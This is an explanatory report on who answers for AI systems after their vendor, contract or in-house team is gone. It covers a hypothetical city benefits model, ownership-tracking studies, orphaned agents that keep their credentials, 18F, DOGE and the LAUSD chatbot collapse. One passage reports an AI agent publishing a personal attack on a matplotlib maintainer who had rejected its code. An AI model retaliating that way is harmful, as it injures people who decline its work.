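# Who remains accountable for AI systems after their vendor, contract or owning team disappears

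## What does it mean for an AI system to have no one answerable for it?

An organisation such as a city, hospital or bank usually buys an AI system from an outside company, signs a contract for its upkeep and assigns a few of its own staff to look after it. The company can close, the contract can expire and the department can merge with another while the software goes on producing scores or recommendations that affect people. Political scientists, philosophers and lawyers have all studied who must then answer for the results, though they do not always mean the same thing by "answer".

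### A hypothetical city and its screening model

Suppose a city pays a housing benefit to 40,000 households and buys a model from a small software company to screen new applications for error and fraud. The model scores each application from 0 to 100. Any application that scores above 70 goes to manual review, which takes about six weeks, and the city pays nothing in the meantime. The company installs the model on the city's own servers and agrees to retrain it every year. Three analysts in the benefits department check a sample of scores each month, and the head of their team has the authority to have the model corrected or switched off.

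In the third year the company becomes insolvent. A larger firm buys its assets, keeps two of its engineers and takes over the city's support contract. That contract expires in the fourth year and neither side renews it. In the fifth year the city merges two departments. One analyst retires, another moves to the tax office, and the head of the team takes a job elsewhere. The scoring job still runs every night because the merger plan does not mention it. Then the city council raises the earnings limit for the benefit. The model still reflects the old rules, so it flags families who now qualify. A bus driver with irregular shifts waits six weeks for money the city owes her and asks why it is late.

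In this story the software company is the vendor, i.e. the outside company that builds, hosts or maintains the system under contract. The city is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on its own cases. The head of the analysts was the system owner, meaning the person or post inside that organisation that must answer for the system and can have it changed or stopped. The bus driver is the affected person, and a regulator, such as a data-protection authority, may take an interest in her case. In the first year, with everyone in place, their powers looked like this:

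| Party | Explain | Change | Stop | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | How it built and tested the model | Can retrain or repair it | No, the city runs the software | Damages under the contract, while solvent |
| Deployer (the city) | Why it uses scores and what staff do with them | Its own procedures; the model only through the vendor | Yes | Arrears and compensation |
| System owner | What the monthly checks found | Can order a correction | Can order a shutdown | No, the money is the city's |
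| Affected person | Her own circumstances | No | Only by way of a complaint or a court | Bears the loss until someone else does |
| Regulator | Can demand an explanation | Can order changes, where the law allows | Can order a halt, where the law allows | Can impose a fine, where the law allows |

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, divides the responses to a failure in a similar way and examines which contracts and market arrangements enable or block each one. Here the arrangements had left most of the explaining and changing to the vendor, and the stopping and paying to the city. Losing one party therefore removes only some of these powers.

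### Accountability, responsibility for a task, and liability

The analyst who loaded the weekly earnings file was responsible for that task. She could do it without error and still have no duty to tell anyone whether the city should score applicants at all. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. Accountability is a duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can question it and impose consequences.

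Liability and accountability often fall on the same party, which is perhaps why people confuse them. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, distinguish the accountable party, who answers, from the liable party, who compensates. If the city's insurer sends the bus driver a cheque, the liability is met, but the model will still flag her neighbour the following week. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* makes the more general point that focusing only on who must compensate overlooks other useful parts of responsibility.

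Liability still matters. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for a range of harms with many contributors. Under strict liability, a party must compensate victims even if nobody proves fault. This moves the cost of bad luck away from the victims and gives whoever is best placed to prevent harm a reason to take care. But that incentive works only if someone can act on it. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes who pays after a failure from what prevents a harmful action beforehand. By the fifth year, the city has a strong financial reason to correct its model, but none of its employees knows that the model needs correcting.

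The definition of accountability used here follows *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens's paper on the institutions of the European Union. Bovens treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, which is whoever can call the actor to account, such as a superior, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must be obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum must then be able to question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

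Scholars have disagreed about whether sanctions belong in the definition of accountability. Bovens includes the possibility of sanctions, because without it an actor is only volunteering information, but prefers the milder word "consequences" because many ombudsmen obtain redress without any formal power to punish. Bovens also distinguishes accountability from transparency and control. If the city published the model's documentation on its website, no particular forum would have to examine it. A person who holds the server password controls the model but may not owe anyone an explanation.

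In Bovens's account, public bodies face at least five kinds of forum: political, legal, administrative, professional and social. He doubts that social forums, made up of clients and interest groups, always qualify, because they often cannot pass judgment or impose sanctions. The bus driver at the counter is in the same position, so she probably needs an ombudsman, a court or a council member to get more than a reply.

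### Why computing made the relation fragile

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that reliance on computers was eroding accountability, and she described four barriers to accountability. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later re-examined these barriers for machine learning. One is the habit of treating "bugs" as a natural hazard that is nobody's fault. Machine learning developers have a new form of this excuse, because they can describe the errors of a model with 94% accuracy as expected. Another barrier is the use of the computer as a scapegoat. Once people have blamed the machine, they stop looking for the people responsible for it.

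The barrier that matters most for abandoned systems is "many hands". Nissenbaum found it at four levels: companies produce software without any one person deciding everything; separate groups, some outside the company, write separate modules; programs depend on other programs; and hardware can fail as well as code. Cooper and colleagues add that developers now build on pre-trained models, which are themselves the product of many hands. They regard tracing a harm through such a chain as a technical challenge that people can address, but this presumably requires that the people and records are still there to consult.

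Bovens had seen the same difficulty in public administration, where time complicates it further. Officials contribute rules and leave before anyone finds out that the rules work badly, so the organisation's conduct comes to rest on "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A forum can respond by holding to account the organisation itself, its most senior official, any of its members, or each individual in proportion to what they did. Courts and auditors often choose the organisation, which saves them from having to identify the individuals at fault. The hypothetical city therefore remains answerable on paper, whatever happens to its staff.

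Nissenbaum's remaining barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies strengthened their property rights over their products while disclaiming liability for harm through licences and terms of service. Cooper and colleagues observe that vendors also invoke trade secrets to keep independent auditors out. A deployer may therefore depend on a product it cannot inspect, from a company that has promised very little.

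### What each loss breaks

When the vendor fails, the city still owes its residents an account, and the ombudsman can still demand one, but the city has lost much of the information it would need to give it. Nobody there knows why the model treats irregular earnings as a warning sign, because the people who chose the training data worked for the vendor. The informing stage fails, which leaves the forum little to debate or judge. The vendor's property rights survive its failure. A buyer may acquire the code, along with a licence that forbids the city to alter it, and decline to take on the vendor's duties to the city, though the outcome depends on insolvency law and the contract.

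The expiry of the contract causes a different problem. The two engineers at the larger firm could still explain the model in an afternoon, but they no longer have to, and the city has no payment to withhold if they refuse.

Losing the in-house team is arguably the worst of these, because the city had two roles. It was the actor that answered to residents, and also the forum that held the vendor to account through its analysts' questions. Once the analysts have gone, the city still exists as a legal body, but nobody there recognises the system the ombudsman's letter refers to, and nobody questions the vendor. A city can lose control of a system in this way while the vendor is solvent and the contract has years to run.

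*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) names two of the conditions that can leave an AI system with no one answerable for it. "Diachronic erosion" is the decay of accountability over time, through handoffs between developers, system updates and drift in a model's behaviour. "Nominal responsibility" is responsibility on paper without the authority to intervene. The paper derives its framework from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. Erosion is based on 21 coded passages and nominal responsibility on only six. These counts show how much material supports each idea, not how common either condition is.

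Nguyen and colleagues argue more broadly that some arrangements leave no one able to answer, and that no effort within such an arrangement can help. This is partly right for the city. The ombudsman's letters cannot help while no post carries both the duty and the means to answer them. But Nguyen and colleagues accept that an arrangement can change, and the city could make a modest change by appointing an owner, recovering the password and hiring the two engineers for a week.

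### What counts as an orphaned system

An orphaned system is a system still running that no one both has the duty to answer for and the means to change.

A system is "running" if it still produces outputs that somebody relies on. The duty is accountability as defined above, owed to a forum. The means are authority, access and enough knowledge to use them. They include the power to have someone else make the change, so a city with a working support contract passes the test even if it employs no programmers. Stopping a system counts as changing it, so a system whose owner can only switch it off is not orphaned, though the remedy is crude.

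An AI system can be orphaned even if the city that deployed it still exists and can shut it down. A city acts only through the people who work for it, and the chief information officer may have the authority to shut down the server without knowing that a benefits decision depends on it.

Industry uses "orphaned" more loosely. Pillar Security's *Discovery of outdated or orphaned AI and agentic assets* covers anything without active maintenance, support or clear ownership. It gives the example of a scheduled task that still runs nightly two years after it was created, though the team that built it has left. That task might well be orphaned in the strict sense too, depending on whether anyone else had taken over the duty and the means.

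After a loss, a system may stop at once, run on unmaintained, or pass to a party with no mandate to run it. If the city's model had stopped on the day the vendor failed, it would not be orphaned, since nothing would be running, but the bus driver could still have a wrong decision on her file. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) uses the term "accountability debris" for responsibilities that remain unresolved after an organisation withdraws a system. The definition of an orphaned system excludes these responsibilities because they call for a different remedy. With no model left to repair, the city must correct records and reopen cases.

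The model that keeps running unmaintained is a clear case of an orphaned system, and the city's model is orphaned from the fifth year. It is orphaned because no one answers for it, not because no one maintains it. A city might deliberately freeze a model under a named owner who reviews its results and can end its use, and that model would not be orphaned. Nor is a system orphaned merely because outsiders cannot find its owner. Nguyen and colleagues describe how an AI agent built on the open-source framework OpenClaw published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library, after its proposed code was rejected. For more than a week, nobody could identify the agent's operator. The agent must have looked much like an orphan to the maintainer, but somebody could presumably have switched it off all along. The case would have been different if the operator had died.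 *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises this possibility for agents that continue without their owners.

The last outcome is the least intuitive because the system is orphaned even though someone still maintains it. If the analyst who moved to the tax office kept her password and still corrects the model on Friday afternoons, the scores may be excellent. But nobody can question her about housing benefit. Her new manager can question her only about tax, and the department that owes residents an explanation does not know what she does. Those with the duty to answer for the system have no working link to the person with the means to do so, and it will remain orphaned until the city gives her the job or gives someone else her access.

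### Installed, hosted and model-dependent systems

Which of these outcomes follows a loss depends a good deal on where the software runs and whose model it uses.

An installed system, like the city's, runs on machines that the deployer controls. It doesn't depend on the vendor day to day, so it can keep running for years after the vendor has gone, becoming less suitable as the rules and the population it was meant for change. The deployer can stop it at any time if someone knows it is there, but may lack the source code, training data or legal right needed to change it.

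A hosted service runs on the vendor's machines, so the city would send each application over a network and receive a score. If the vendor shuts its servers down, the service stops at once, and records held only by the vendor may be lost. If another company takes over the servers and keeps them running, the city could be receiving scores from a company it has no agreement with. The city can stop sending applications at any time, but it cannot repair the service.

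A model-dependent system is software built on another company's model. The city's vendor might write software that sends each application to a large language model and asks for a summary of possible errors. The vendor controls its own software and its prompts, the instructions sent with each case, but the model's developer decides when to change or withdraw the model. This adds a third company to the chain, often one with which the city has no contract. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes how companies in such chains may accept responsibility only for the components they directly control. They may also see little else. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation can add its own prompts and see only those, although the combination shapes the final output. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), companies tend to keep what they know about risks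 to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, and some risks arise only from how the parts interact.

Real systems mix these arrangements. A vendor can host an application that depends on another company's model, so the failure of either company may end the service. A city that downloads a publicly released model and keeps the copy on its own servers is closer to having an installed system, because the developer cannot switch that copy off.

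## How do systems lose their owners inside organisations that survive?

The hypothetical city lost the owner of its screening model through ordinary staff changes, which its personnel office presumably handled correctly. This is ownership decay, in which the recorded owner of a system gradually stops matching anyone able to look after it. It can happen in an otherwise well-run organisation, without a bankruptcy or an expired contract.

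### How the name and the person come apart

The process begins when someone records an owner's name. Many organisations keep an inventory of their software and equipment, with a field for each item's owner. Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues (2026) observe in *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership* that people fill in such fields by hand or copy them from other records of the same kind. The entry is probably accurate when it is made. For the city's model, it would have named the head of the benefits analysts.

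When the system's owner leaves, the IT department disables her email account and logins as part of its routine for leavers, but that routine doesn't cover her responsibility for the system. The inventory still lists her as the owner, so an auditor who checks only that every system has a named owner would not notice the problem.

Her team's knowledge of the model now survives mainly in tickets, where staff report faults or ask for changes, and in the code history, which lists who changed which lines and when. These records don't replace a handover. A ticket may record that someone lowered a threshold in March but not why. The code history identifies authors, but Koana, Le and colleagues (2024) caution in *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* that the author of a piece of code is not necessarily its owner, because colleagues review it and staff change. They found 28 different definitions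 of ownership in the research literature, so even specialists looking for "the owner" of a program may be looking for different people.

Meanwhile the model keeps running, because its nightly job uses a service account, which belongs to a program rather than to any of these people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how such accounts are created outside the procedures for staff who join, move or leave, hold standing permissions and are never reviewed. It focuses on the security risk, since a forgotten account that can read a customer database is a permanent, unmonitored path to personal data. Engineers are right to use service accounts to keep jobs running when staff leave, but these accounts also hide the loss of an owner. If the city's job had run under the analyst's own login, it would have stopped soon after she retired, and somebody would have had to ask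 whose it was.

### Facebook's map of owners

At a large technology company, nobody can find missing owners just by asking around. *Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook, now Meta, tried to automate the search. The company had a few hundred types of software asset, including source files, database tables and scheduled data pipelines (jobs that move or transform data at set times), and it had many millions of files alone. A map linked each asset to an owner, usually an individual employee or an on-call rotation, a group whose members take turns responding to faults.

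Escalation procedures normally ensured that every asset had an owner. It was harder to ensure that the owner on the map was still the most suitable one, which Ahlgren and colleagues call "ownership health". Their system, Ownesty, searched the company's logs for people who had worked with an asset, for example by taking administrative actions on a database. Simple rules could often narrow thousands of employees to a shortlist of 3 to 100. A model trained on engineers' past decisions to accept or reject suggested owners then ranked the candidates. The developers favoured decision trees because people can read them, and an engineer who receives an unfamiliar pipeline wants to know why. Staff could accept or reject the suggestion, and accepting it updated the map.

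Facebook recorded about 10,000 changes of owner in four months for one important type of pipeline, which had about 100,000 assets. The company was deliberately cleaning up its records, and on several days it changed hundreds of owners, so the figure is not a natural rate of decay. It may also count a pipeline twice if the pipeline changed hands twice. Still, it suggests that even a company with money, data and a strong interest in accurate records had thousands of entries to change once it looked.

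The paper does not report how often Ownesty's suggestions were right, but it does note that the best candidates for some assets may have just left the team or the company. The logs then point to people who are no longer there, a problem that better software would not fix.

An AI model depends on the pipeline that supplies its data. The city's model needs the weekly earnings file, which a scheduled job has to deliver. An analyst could own the model while nobody owns that job, and her monthly checks would then be her only protection against a change in the file.

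### A search for the owners of 100 cloud resources

Gilat and colleagues at Sola Security, a security vendor, tested a newer version of the same idea in November 2026. They studied one organisation with 73 people in its staff directory and more than 59,000 resources, including databases, gateways and security certificates, in a single account at Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing. Customers can label each resource, and there are standard labels for the owner and the team, but the organisation did not use these labels.

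Since there was no recorded owner to look up, Gilat and colleagues defined ownership by the strength of the tie between a person and a resource:

| Tie | What the organisation's records show | Usual weight |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit owner | The person's name is on the resource, or they created it | 1.0 |
| Direct work | They build, change, run or answer for it | 1.0 |
| Indirect work | They do the same for something around it | 0.5 |
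| Relies on it | They use it or report problems with it | 0.25 |
| Peripheral | A weak link, such as a mention | 0.1 |

The weights shift in some cases. If nobody does direct work on a resource, for example, indirect work counts in full.

The researchers tested two systems on finding the owners of 100 resources of 50 types. Their own system first studied how this organisation kept its records, such as whether a certain label leads to a code repository, and then sent AI agents through the tickets, code history, audit log and staff directories. The other, a general-purpose coding agent, used the same underlying model and had read-only access to the organisation's live platforms, but did not study the records beforehand. Because no answer key existed, the researchers pooled the candidates from both systems, rejected people who had left or did not appear in the directories, and had a language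 model check the evidence for the rest.

Their main measure, weighted recall, is the total weight of the verified people a system found divided by the total weight of all the verified people in the pool. Suppose a certificate's pool contains one person who works on it directly (1.0) and another who only runs its surroundings (0.5). A system that finds only the first person scores 1.0/1.5, or 67%, and one that finds only the second scores 33%.

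The specialised system reached 92.1% and the general agent 54.8%. The specialised system proposed at least one verified owner for 99 of the 100 resources, compared with 89 for the general agent. They performed almost equally when a name was already attached to the resource, finding 47 and 48 of the 49 explicit owners. The gap came from resources with no explicit owner, where the specialised system found 117 of the 123 people who did direct work and the general agent found 47. Each search cost less than 70 cents, excluding the initial study of the organisation's records.

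This is encouraging for anyone who inherits a badly documented system, but it comes from one small organisation with one cloud provider, and Gilat and colleagues did not test the method elsewhere. The pool contained only people whom at least one of the two systems had found, so true recall may be lower. The language model's judgements of the evidence matched the researchers' hand labels on 23 borderline cases, but the researchers did not run a study of its agreement with human judges. The general agent also received no definition of ownership, which may explain part of its deficit.

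Old systems are also harder to trace because the records do not go back far enough. The audit log covered 90 days, the code history two years and the tickets two and a half years. A model that a departed team installed five years ago and nobody has touched since would leave few traces in these records, yet it is the kind of system most likely to need the search.

### Knowing a system and having to answer for it

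A "verified owner" in this study is someone the records connect to a resource, who may not have been told that they own it. For one gateway with no recorded owner, the search found three people, one of them only because they had filed a ticket about its size. Gilat and colleagues deliberately treat building, changing, operating and being responsible for a resource as equivalent. This suits their purpose of sending a security warning to somebody who can act on it.

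An ombudsman's letter about the bus driver has to reach someone whose current job includes answering for the model. In the city, a search of this kind would probably rank the analyst who moved to the tax office first. The evidence for choosing her would be excellent, but she would have no authority over housing benefit. To make her the system owner, a manager would have to add the duty to her job, give her the time and access it requires, and tell the benefits department to direct questions to her.

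Facebook's procedure came closer to appointing an owner, because a person could refuse and an acceptance changed the official ownership map. Ahlgren and colleagues still describe the decision as a social one that involves delegation and escalation and cannot be settled by evidence from logs alone. An engineer who accepts 40 pipelines at once is officially responsible for them but may not have the means to carry out that duty.

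The searches are more useful as a warning that a resource has lost its owner. Gilat and colleagues do not count service accounts or departed staff as owners, so a search should return no name for a resource whose builders have all left. For one of their hundred network resources, neither system returned a verified owner. An organisation that ran such a search every few months could focus on resources with no named owner and those whose recorded owner no longer matches the people doing the work.

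### AI agents that outlast their makers

AI agents add another way for systems to lose their owners, because an agent may hold its creator's access to other software. An agent here is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with other software, such as reading messages or updating customer records, and it needs credentials to do so. According to Obsidian Security, a security vendor, this can happen in two common products. An agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio uses the credentials of the employee who created it, and one in Salesforce's Agentforce may run on the creator's service account. When the employer disables the creator's own account, the credentials inside the agent often remain valid, and the agent continues to work. Obsidian Security describes one enterprise that discovered 377 Copilot agents through a security assessment.

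The leaver's routine is unreliable even for people. According to TechRadar's *Insider risk on the rise*, CloudEagle, another vendor, estimates that 48% of former staff still have credentials for company applications months after leaving. Agents are harder to cover, and they are surrounded by a larger number of software accounts. *AI Identity* (2026) cites an analysis of 27 million such accounts in companies, which found 144 for every human account. It also cites survey figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. If five agents share a key, revoking it to stop one also stops the other four, so an administrator has a good reason not to revoke it.

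The most direct measurements come from Arrakis Security, which examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that about 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days and 44% had not run for 180. The idle agents kept their credentials and connections. Arrakis's chief executive said this happens because "in most companies nobody owns it".

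The data do not fully support that explanation. Some agents run only once a quarter, so an agent that has been inactive for 60 days may not have been forgotten, and Arrakis did not report how many of the agents' makers had left. A dormant agent is also not an orphaned system as defined here, since nobody relies on its output. But it can restart without an owner's decision. Around a quarter of the dormant agents would start if they received an unsigned request from outside the organisation, and would then act with whatever access they still had.

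Most of this evidence comes from vendors that sell the remedy. Arrakis at least measured real systems, though companies that hire it may have more agents, or more worries about them, than others. Okta, which sells identity software, surveyed more than 300 security executives for *Global CISO Insights 2026* and found that fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026 and found that responsibility for agents' access was fragmented, as Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports. These surveys record what professionals believe about their own organisations, not how many agents remain after their makers have gone. How agents lose their owners is therefore much better established than how often it happens.

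Researchers broadly agree that organisations should manage an agent's identity and access from registration to removal. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) notes that a standard protocol already synchronises employees' access with personnel records as they join, change roles and leave. It proposes a similar life cycle for agents, ending in a removal that someone can verify. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) would have organisations register an owner, an operator and a list of permitted tools for each agent. It considers withdrawing an agent's access more difficult than offboarding an employee, because a finished task, a changed model or a leaked credential can each be a reason to do it. It also notes that an agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email without any new code. The owner may then be accountable for an agent very different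 from the one they approved. The register's record of who owns each agent will also become outdated unless a departure in the personnel system forces someone to update it.

### Open-source projects after their main developers leave

Outsiders can rarely watch a system lose its owners inside a company, but they can in open-source software, where the code history is public. Many open-source projects have a very low "truck factor", researchers' term for the smallest number of developers whose sudden loss would leave a project in serious trouble.

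*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) examined 1,932 popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and classed 315 of them (16%) as abandoned. Of these, 128 (41%) survived because new core developers took over. A departure may also be temporary. *Myth* (2024), a paper that questions whether the loss of core developers is critical, describes an earlier study of 18 projects in which every core developer took at least one break. In that study, 45% of them disengaged completely for a year or more, and developers who abandoned a project had a 35% to 55% chance of returning.

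Programs often lose the people who know them best, and they often survive it. Rescue is probably less common inside an organisation than it was for these projects, which were popular and let any stranger who wanted to help read the code and past discussions without asking. A stranger can't volunteer to look after a city's benefits model. The city can order an employee to do it, but only if a manager knows that the model needs someone.

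The rescues also leave a gap in accountability. A new maintainer can change the software, and may do it very well, but takes on no duty to the people whom a deployer scores with it. If that deployer copied an old version years ago, the new maintainer's corrections will not reach it until somebody installs them.

### What 18F left behind

A government can also remove a whole team in a day. On 1 March 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages buildings, purchasing and shared technology for the US government, closed its technology consultancy, 18F. Early audits had found that 18F broke federal and GSA rules and cost more than it earned in fees. By its tenth anniversary in March 2024, it had completed 455 projects for 34 agencies and several other federal bodies, according to Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* (2025).

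In 18F's *Interrupted projects*, former employees say that neither the project teams nor the partner agencies had any notice of the closure or time to hand over information or materials. The former employees are contesting the closure, so they have an interest in showing the damage, but their account is specific about how far each project had come.

| System or project | State when 18F closed | Who had it afterwards |
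|---|---|---|
| Direct File, a free tax-filing service | Running, in the middle of the filing season | The Internal Revenue Service, until the administration cancelled it in autumn 2025 |
| Weather.gov | Pilot of a new site online | The National Weather Service, still dependent on the old technology |
| Case-management software for unaccompanied migrant children | Old system in use; replacement four months into a two-year plan | The Office of Refugee Resettlement, with the old system |
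| Data standard for environmental reviews | In development | A new team, which needed time to learn the work |
| Passport application system | In development | The State Department, without a proper handover |
| Website for Maryland's family leave programme | Work just begun | The state; former staff do not know what became of it |

In nearly all of these cases 18F had been something like an in-house vendor. The partner agency was the deployer, and on 2 March it still had a duty to answer for its services, but it had lost the people who could explain the work and finish it. The evidence therefore shows agencies that had to keep using old software because work on its replacement had stopped, rather than many running systems with nobody answerable for them. Having to keep old software is a less visible harm and may last longer. The case-management system already suffered frequent outages, and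 some children had lost medical records or documents that could have helped place them with safe sponsors.

It was clearer who took over the platforms that GSA itself ran. 18F had belonged to GSA's Technology Transformation Services, and that unit kept Login.gov, which Biometric Update's *Chaos and consequences in Trump's government-wide digital overhaul* says more than 100 million Americans use to reach public services. It also kept cloud.gov, the government's hosting platform, and three other priority programmes. But its staff fell by 67% between January and October 2025, according to the GSA Office of Inspector General's *Assessment of GSA's Management and Performance Challenges* (2025). The inspectors warned that services to other agencies might deteriorate, but they did not report that any of the five programmes had lost its owner.

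Their most relevant finding for automated systems concerns robotic process automation, software that carries out repetitive office tasks, in another part of GSA. In August 2024 they had told the agency to strengthen the software's security. GSA accepted the work but later asked for an extra year to make the corrections, because it had lost many staff and "some key personnel are no longer at GSA". Its IT office had shrunk by 40%.

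The inspectors' other examples don't involve software, but they show the same problem. A construction contractor called the inspectors because the entire government team on its project had left and it had no contact details for any replacements. The new contracting officer, brought in by GSA from another region, had no access to the contract file. In the finance office, about 30% of staff took a resignation offer so quickly that many never handed over their roles, and some internal controls broke down. A later audit found that federal agencies did not know whom to contact at GSA about their buildings, according to Government Executive's *Severe staffing cuts at GSA are harming agencies across government, watchdog says* (2026).

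MeriTalk reported that the inspector general also planned to examine the 18F closure during fiscal 2026. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Audit Reports* from 27 August to 10 November 2026 include no such inspection.

### What the DOGE unit left behind

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was different because many of its people stayed. President Trump created it in January 2025 to modernise federal technology, and later orders added cutting staff and contracts. It was set up within the existing US Digital Service, which the White House renamed the US DOGE Service. Forty of the old service's employees lost their jobs and 21 resigned, according to Biometric Update. According to a partisan report by the House Oversight Democrats, one of those dismissed had been responsible for the security of the website where veterans find their benefits and medical records, which the Department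 of Veterans Affairs still had, and expected its security to get worse.

DOGE's temporary organisation expired on 4 July 2026. The president's order did not end the wider US DOGE Service, so its staff and the DOGE teams inside agencies could carry on, according to *DOGE* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. OPB's *The DOGE mindset is still central to the Trump administration's agenda* (2025) reports that by December 2025 many DOGE staff had already become permanent employees of the agencies they had been loaned to. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *DOGE was supposed to be dead. Its remnants are everywhere* (2026) counts nearly two dozen people hired or vetted by DOGE who remain in government. Others work at the National Design Studio, a White House unit of about 100 people that some of its members regard as DOGE's successor.

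At least one DOGE product has an identifiable new owner. DOGE engineers built a website to replace the paper forms that the government stores in a Pennsylvania mine when federal employees retire. At the end of June 2026, the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency, announced that it would stop sending paper there. The agency now depends on the website, and retirees can complain to it about problems.

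Responsibility is less clear for DOGE's data work. OPB reports that after DOGE faded from the news, the overhaul of a federal database for checking citizenship continued, as did demands that states hand over information on food aid recipients. At least some of these efforts wrongly flagged US citizens. A wrongly flagged citizen can complain to the agency that acted on the flag, but the agency's ability to explain it may depend on whether the engineers who designed the match still work there.

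Auditors have not been able to establish how far DOGE's work extended. GAO asked six agencies which systems their DOGE teams could enter. Four together named more than 23 systems, but did not provide enough information for GAO to determine what the teams could view or alter. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not answer. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that two agencies disputed GAO's authority to investigate. GAO did find that the Treasury's payments bureau had given its DOGE team broad access without fully applying its own security controls. At the National Labor Relations Board, it found no sign that the team had used any of the systems GAO examined.

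These audits covered access and security rules, and did not trace who took over the software that DOGE teams wrote or changed. In one lawsuit over agency data, the administration argued for dismissal because DOGE would soon cease to exist, and a federal judge refused on 26 June 2026. In Bovens's terms, the agencies remain as actors and GAO as a forum, but the first step, in which the actor informs the forum, has largely failed. Without a list of what DOGE built or altered, GAO cannot check whether each item has an owner.

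## What happens to a customer's AI system when the vendor becomes insolvent?

A customer that knows who owns each of its systems can still lose the company that keeps one of them working. When a company becomes insolvent, meaning it cannot pay its debts, control of its code, contracts and records usually passes to someone whose job is to raise money for its creditors. That person has no particular duty to keep a customer's software running. The hypothetical city was lucky that a larger firm bought its vendor's assets and took over the support contract, since no such buyer emerged in the Los Angeles school district's case.

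### The Los Angeles school chatbot

In June 2023 the board of the Los Angeles Unified School District, the second-largest in the United States, approved a $6.2 million contract for AllHere Education, a Boston start-up, to build an AI assistant for students and parents. Until then AllHere had mainly sold a service that texted families when children missed school. *Future of LAUSD's AI student chatbot in doubt 3 months after launch* (Chapman, 2024) reports that the contract ran for two years with three optional one-year renewals. The "five years" in many accounts was therefore a maximum.

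The district's superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, unveiled the assistant, a smiling sun named Ed, on 20 March 2024. It had a web portal that gathered grades, assignments and other records, and a chatbot that answered questions about them. Carvalho announced that 55,000 students in 101 schools would have the chatbot immediately. Keierleber and Moore (2026), in *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal*, note that in later accounts, the chatbot went to only a sample of students and parents at each of a small number of schools.

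On 14 June 2024 AllHere furloughed most of its 50 or so employees. Its founder and chief executive, Joanna Smith-Griffin, had already left or left at about that time. The Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD shelves its hyped AI chatbot* reports the district's account that it disconnected the chatbot, Ed, the same day and had seen no sign of trouble before then. The switch-off date is open to some doubt. On 20 June AllHere's chief technology officer, Toby Jackson, wrote that he had stayed on with a very small team to prevent interruptions to Ed. Later that month the district was still telling reporters that any buyer of AllHere would continue the service. *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data* (Keierleber, 2024) adds that the district did not respond to a request for documents showing when it had disabled the tool.

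By then the district had paid about $3 million. It stopped payment on a pending invoice, according to LAist's *Communities demand transparency after Ed, LAUSD's AI chatbot, fails*, and kept the portal, where families could still find the same information through menus and links. AllHere had supplied the people who monitored the chatbot's answers, and the district said it would bring the chatbot back only once people were monitoring it again.

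AllHere filed for liquidation in Delaware on 13 August 2024, Russ reported the next day in *Schools Chatbot Co. Seeks Liquidation Amid Data Concerns* (2024). Some later accounts date the filing to September, when Jackson answered questions at a bankruptcy hearing. Federal agents arrested Smith-Griffin on 19 November. The U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024) lists charges of securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. Prosecutors allege that she told investors the company had about $3.7 million in revenue in 2020, when it had about $11,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Founder of company that created LAUSD chatbot charged with fraud* (2024). She pleaded not guilty. When Keierleber and Moore checked the court file in March 2026, they found no activity since September 2025.

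FBI agents searched Superintendent Carvalho's home and office on 25 February 2026, and sources told the Los Angeles Times that the searches were connected to the AllHere contract. He denied wrongdoing and resigned on 21 June. Prosecutors had not charged him with any crime as of 23 June, according to *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026).

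### The warnings about student data

Chris Whiteley, AllHere's senior director of software engineering until it laid him off in April 2024, had written to the district and its inspector general before the collapse. *Whistleblower* (Keierleber, 2024) reports his allegation that the chatbot put students' personal information into every prompt it sent to the language model, even when the question did not require it. He said that typing "Hello" produced the student's grades and progress towards graduation. He also alleged that seven out of eight requests went to servers abroad, although the contract barred AllHere from storing student data outside the United States without the district's written consent. Whiteley later added that if a mother of ten asked about her youngest son's timetable, the tool processed data about all ten children.

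Whiteley gave reporters source code that showed processing on foreign servers, which supports this part of his account. There is no evidence that anyone stole or leaked data through Ed. Whiteley said he knew of no breach, and Carvalho said that AllHere had denied the allegations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Carvalho, who unplugged school AI chatbot, wants task force*. *AllHere Founder Faked Financial Consultant Emails, Defrauded Investors, Federal Prosecutors Allege* (Fittes, 2024) reports that the fraud indictment does not cover the matter.

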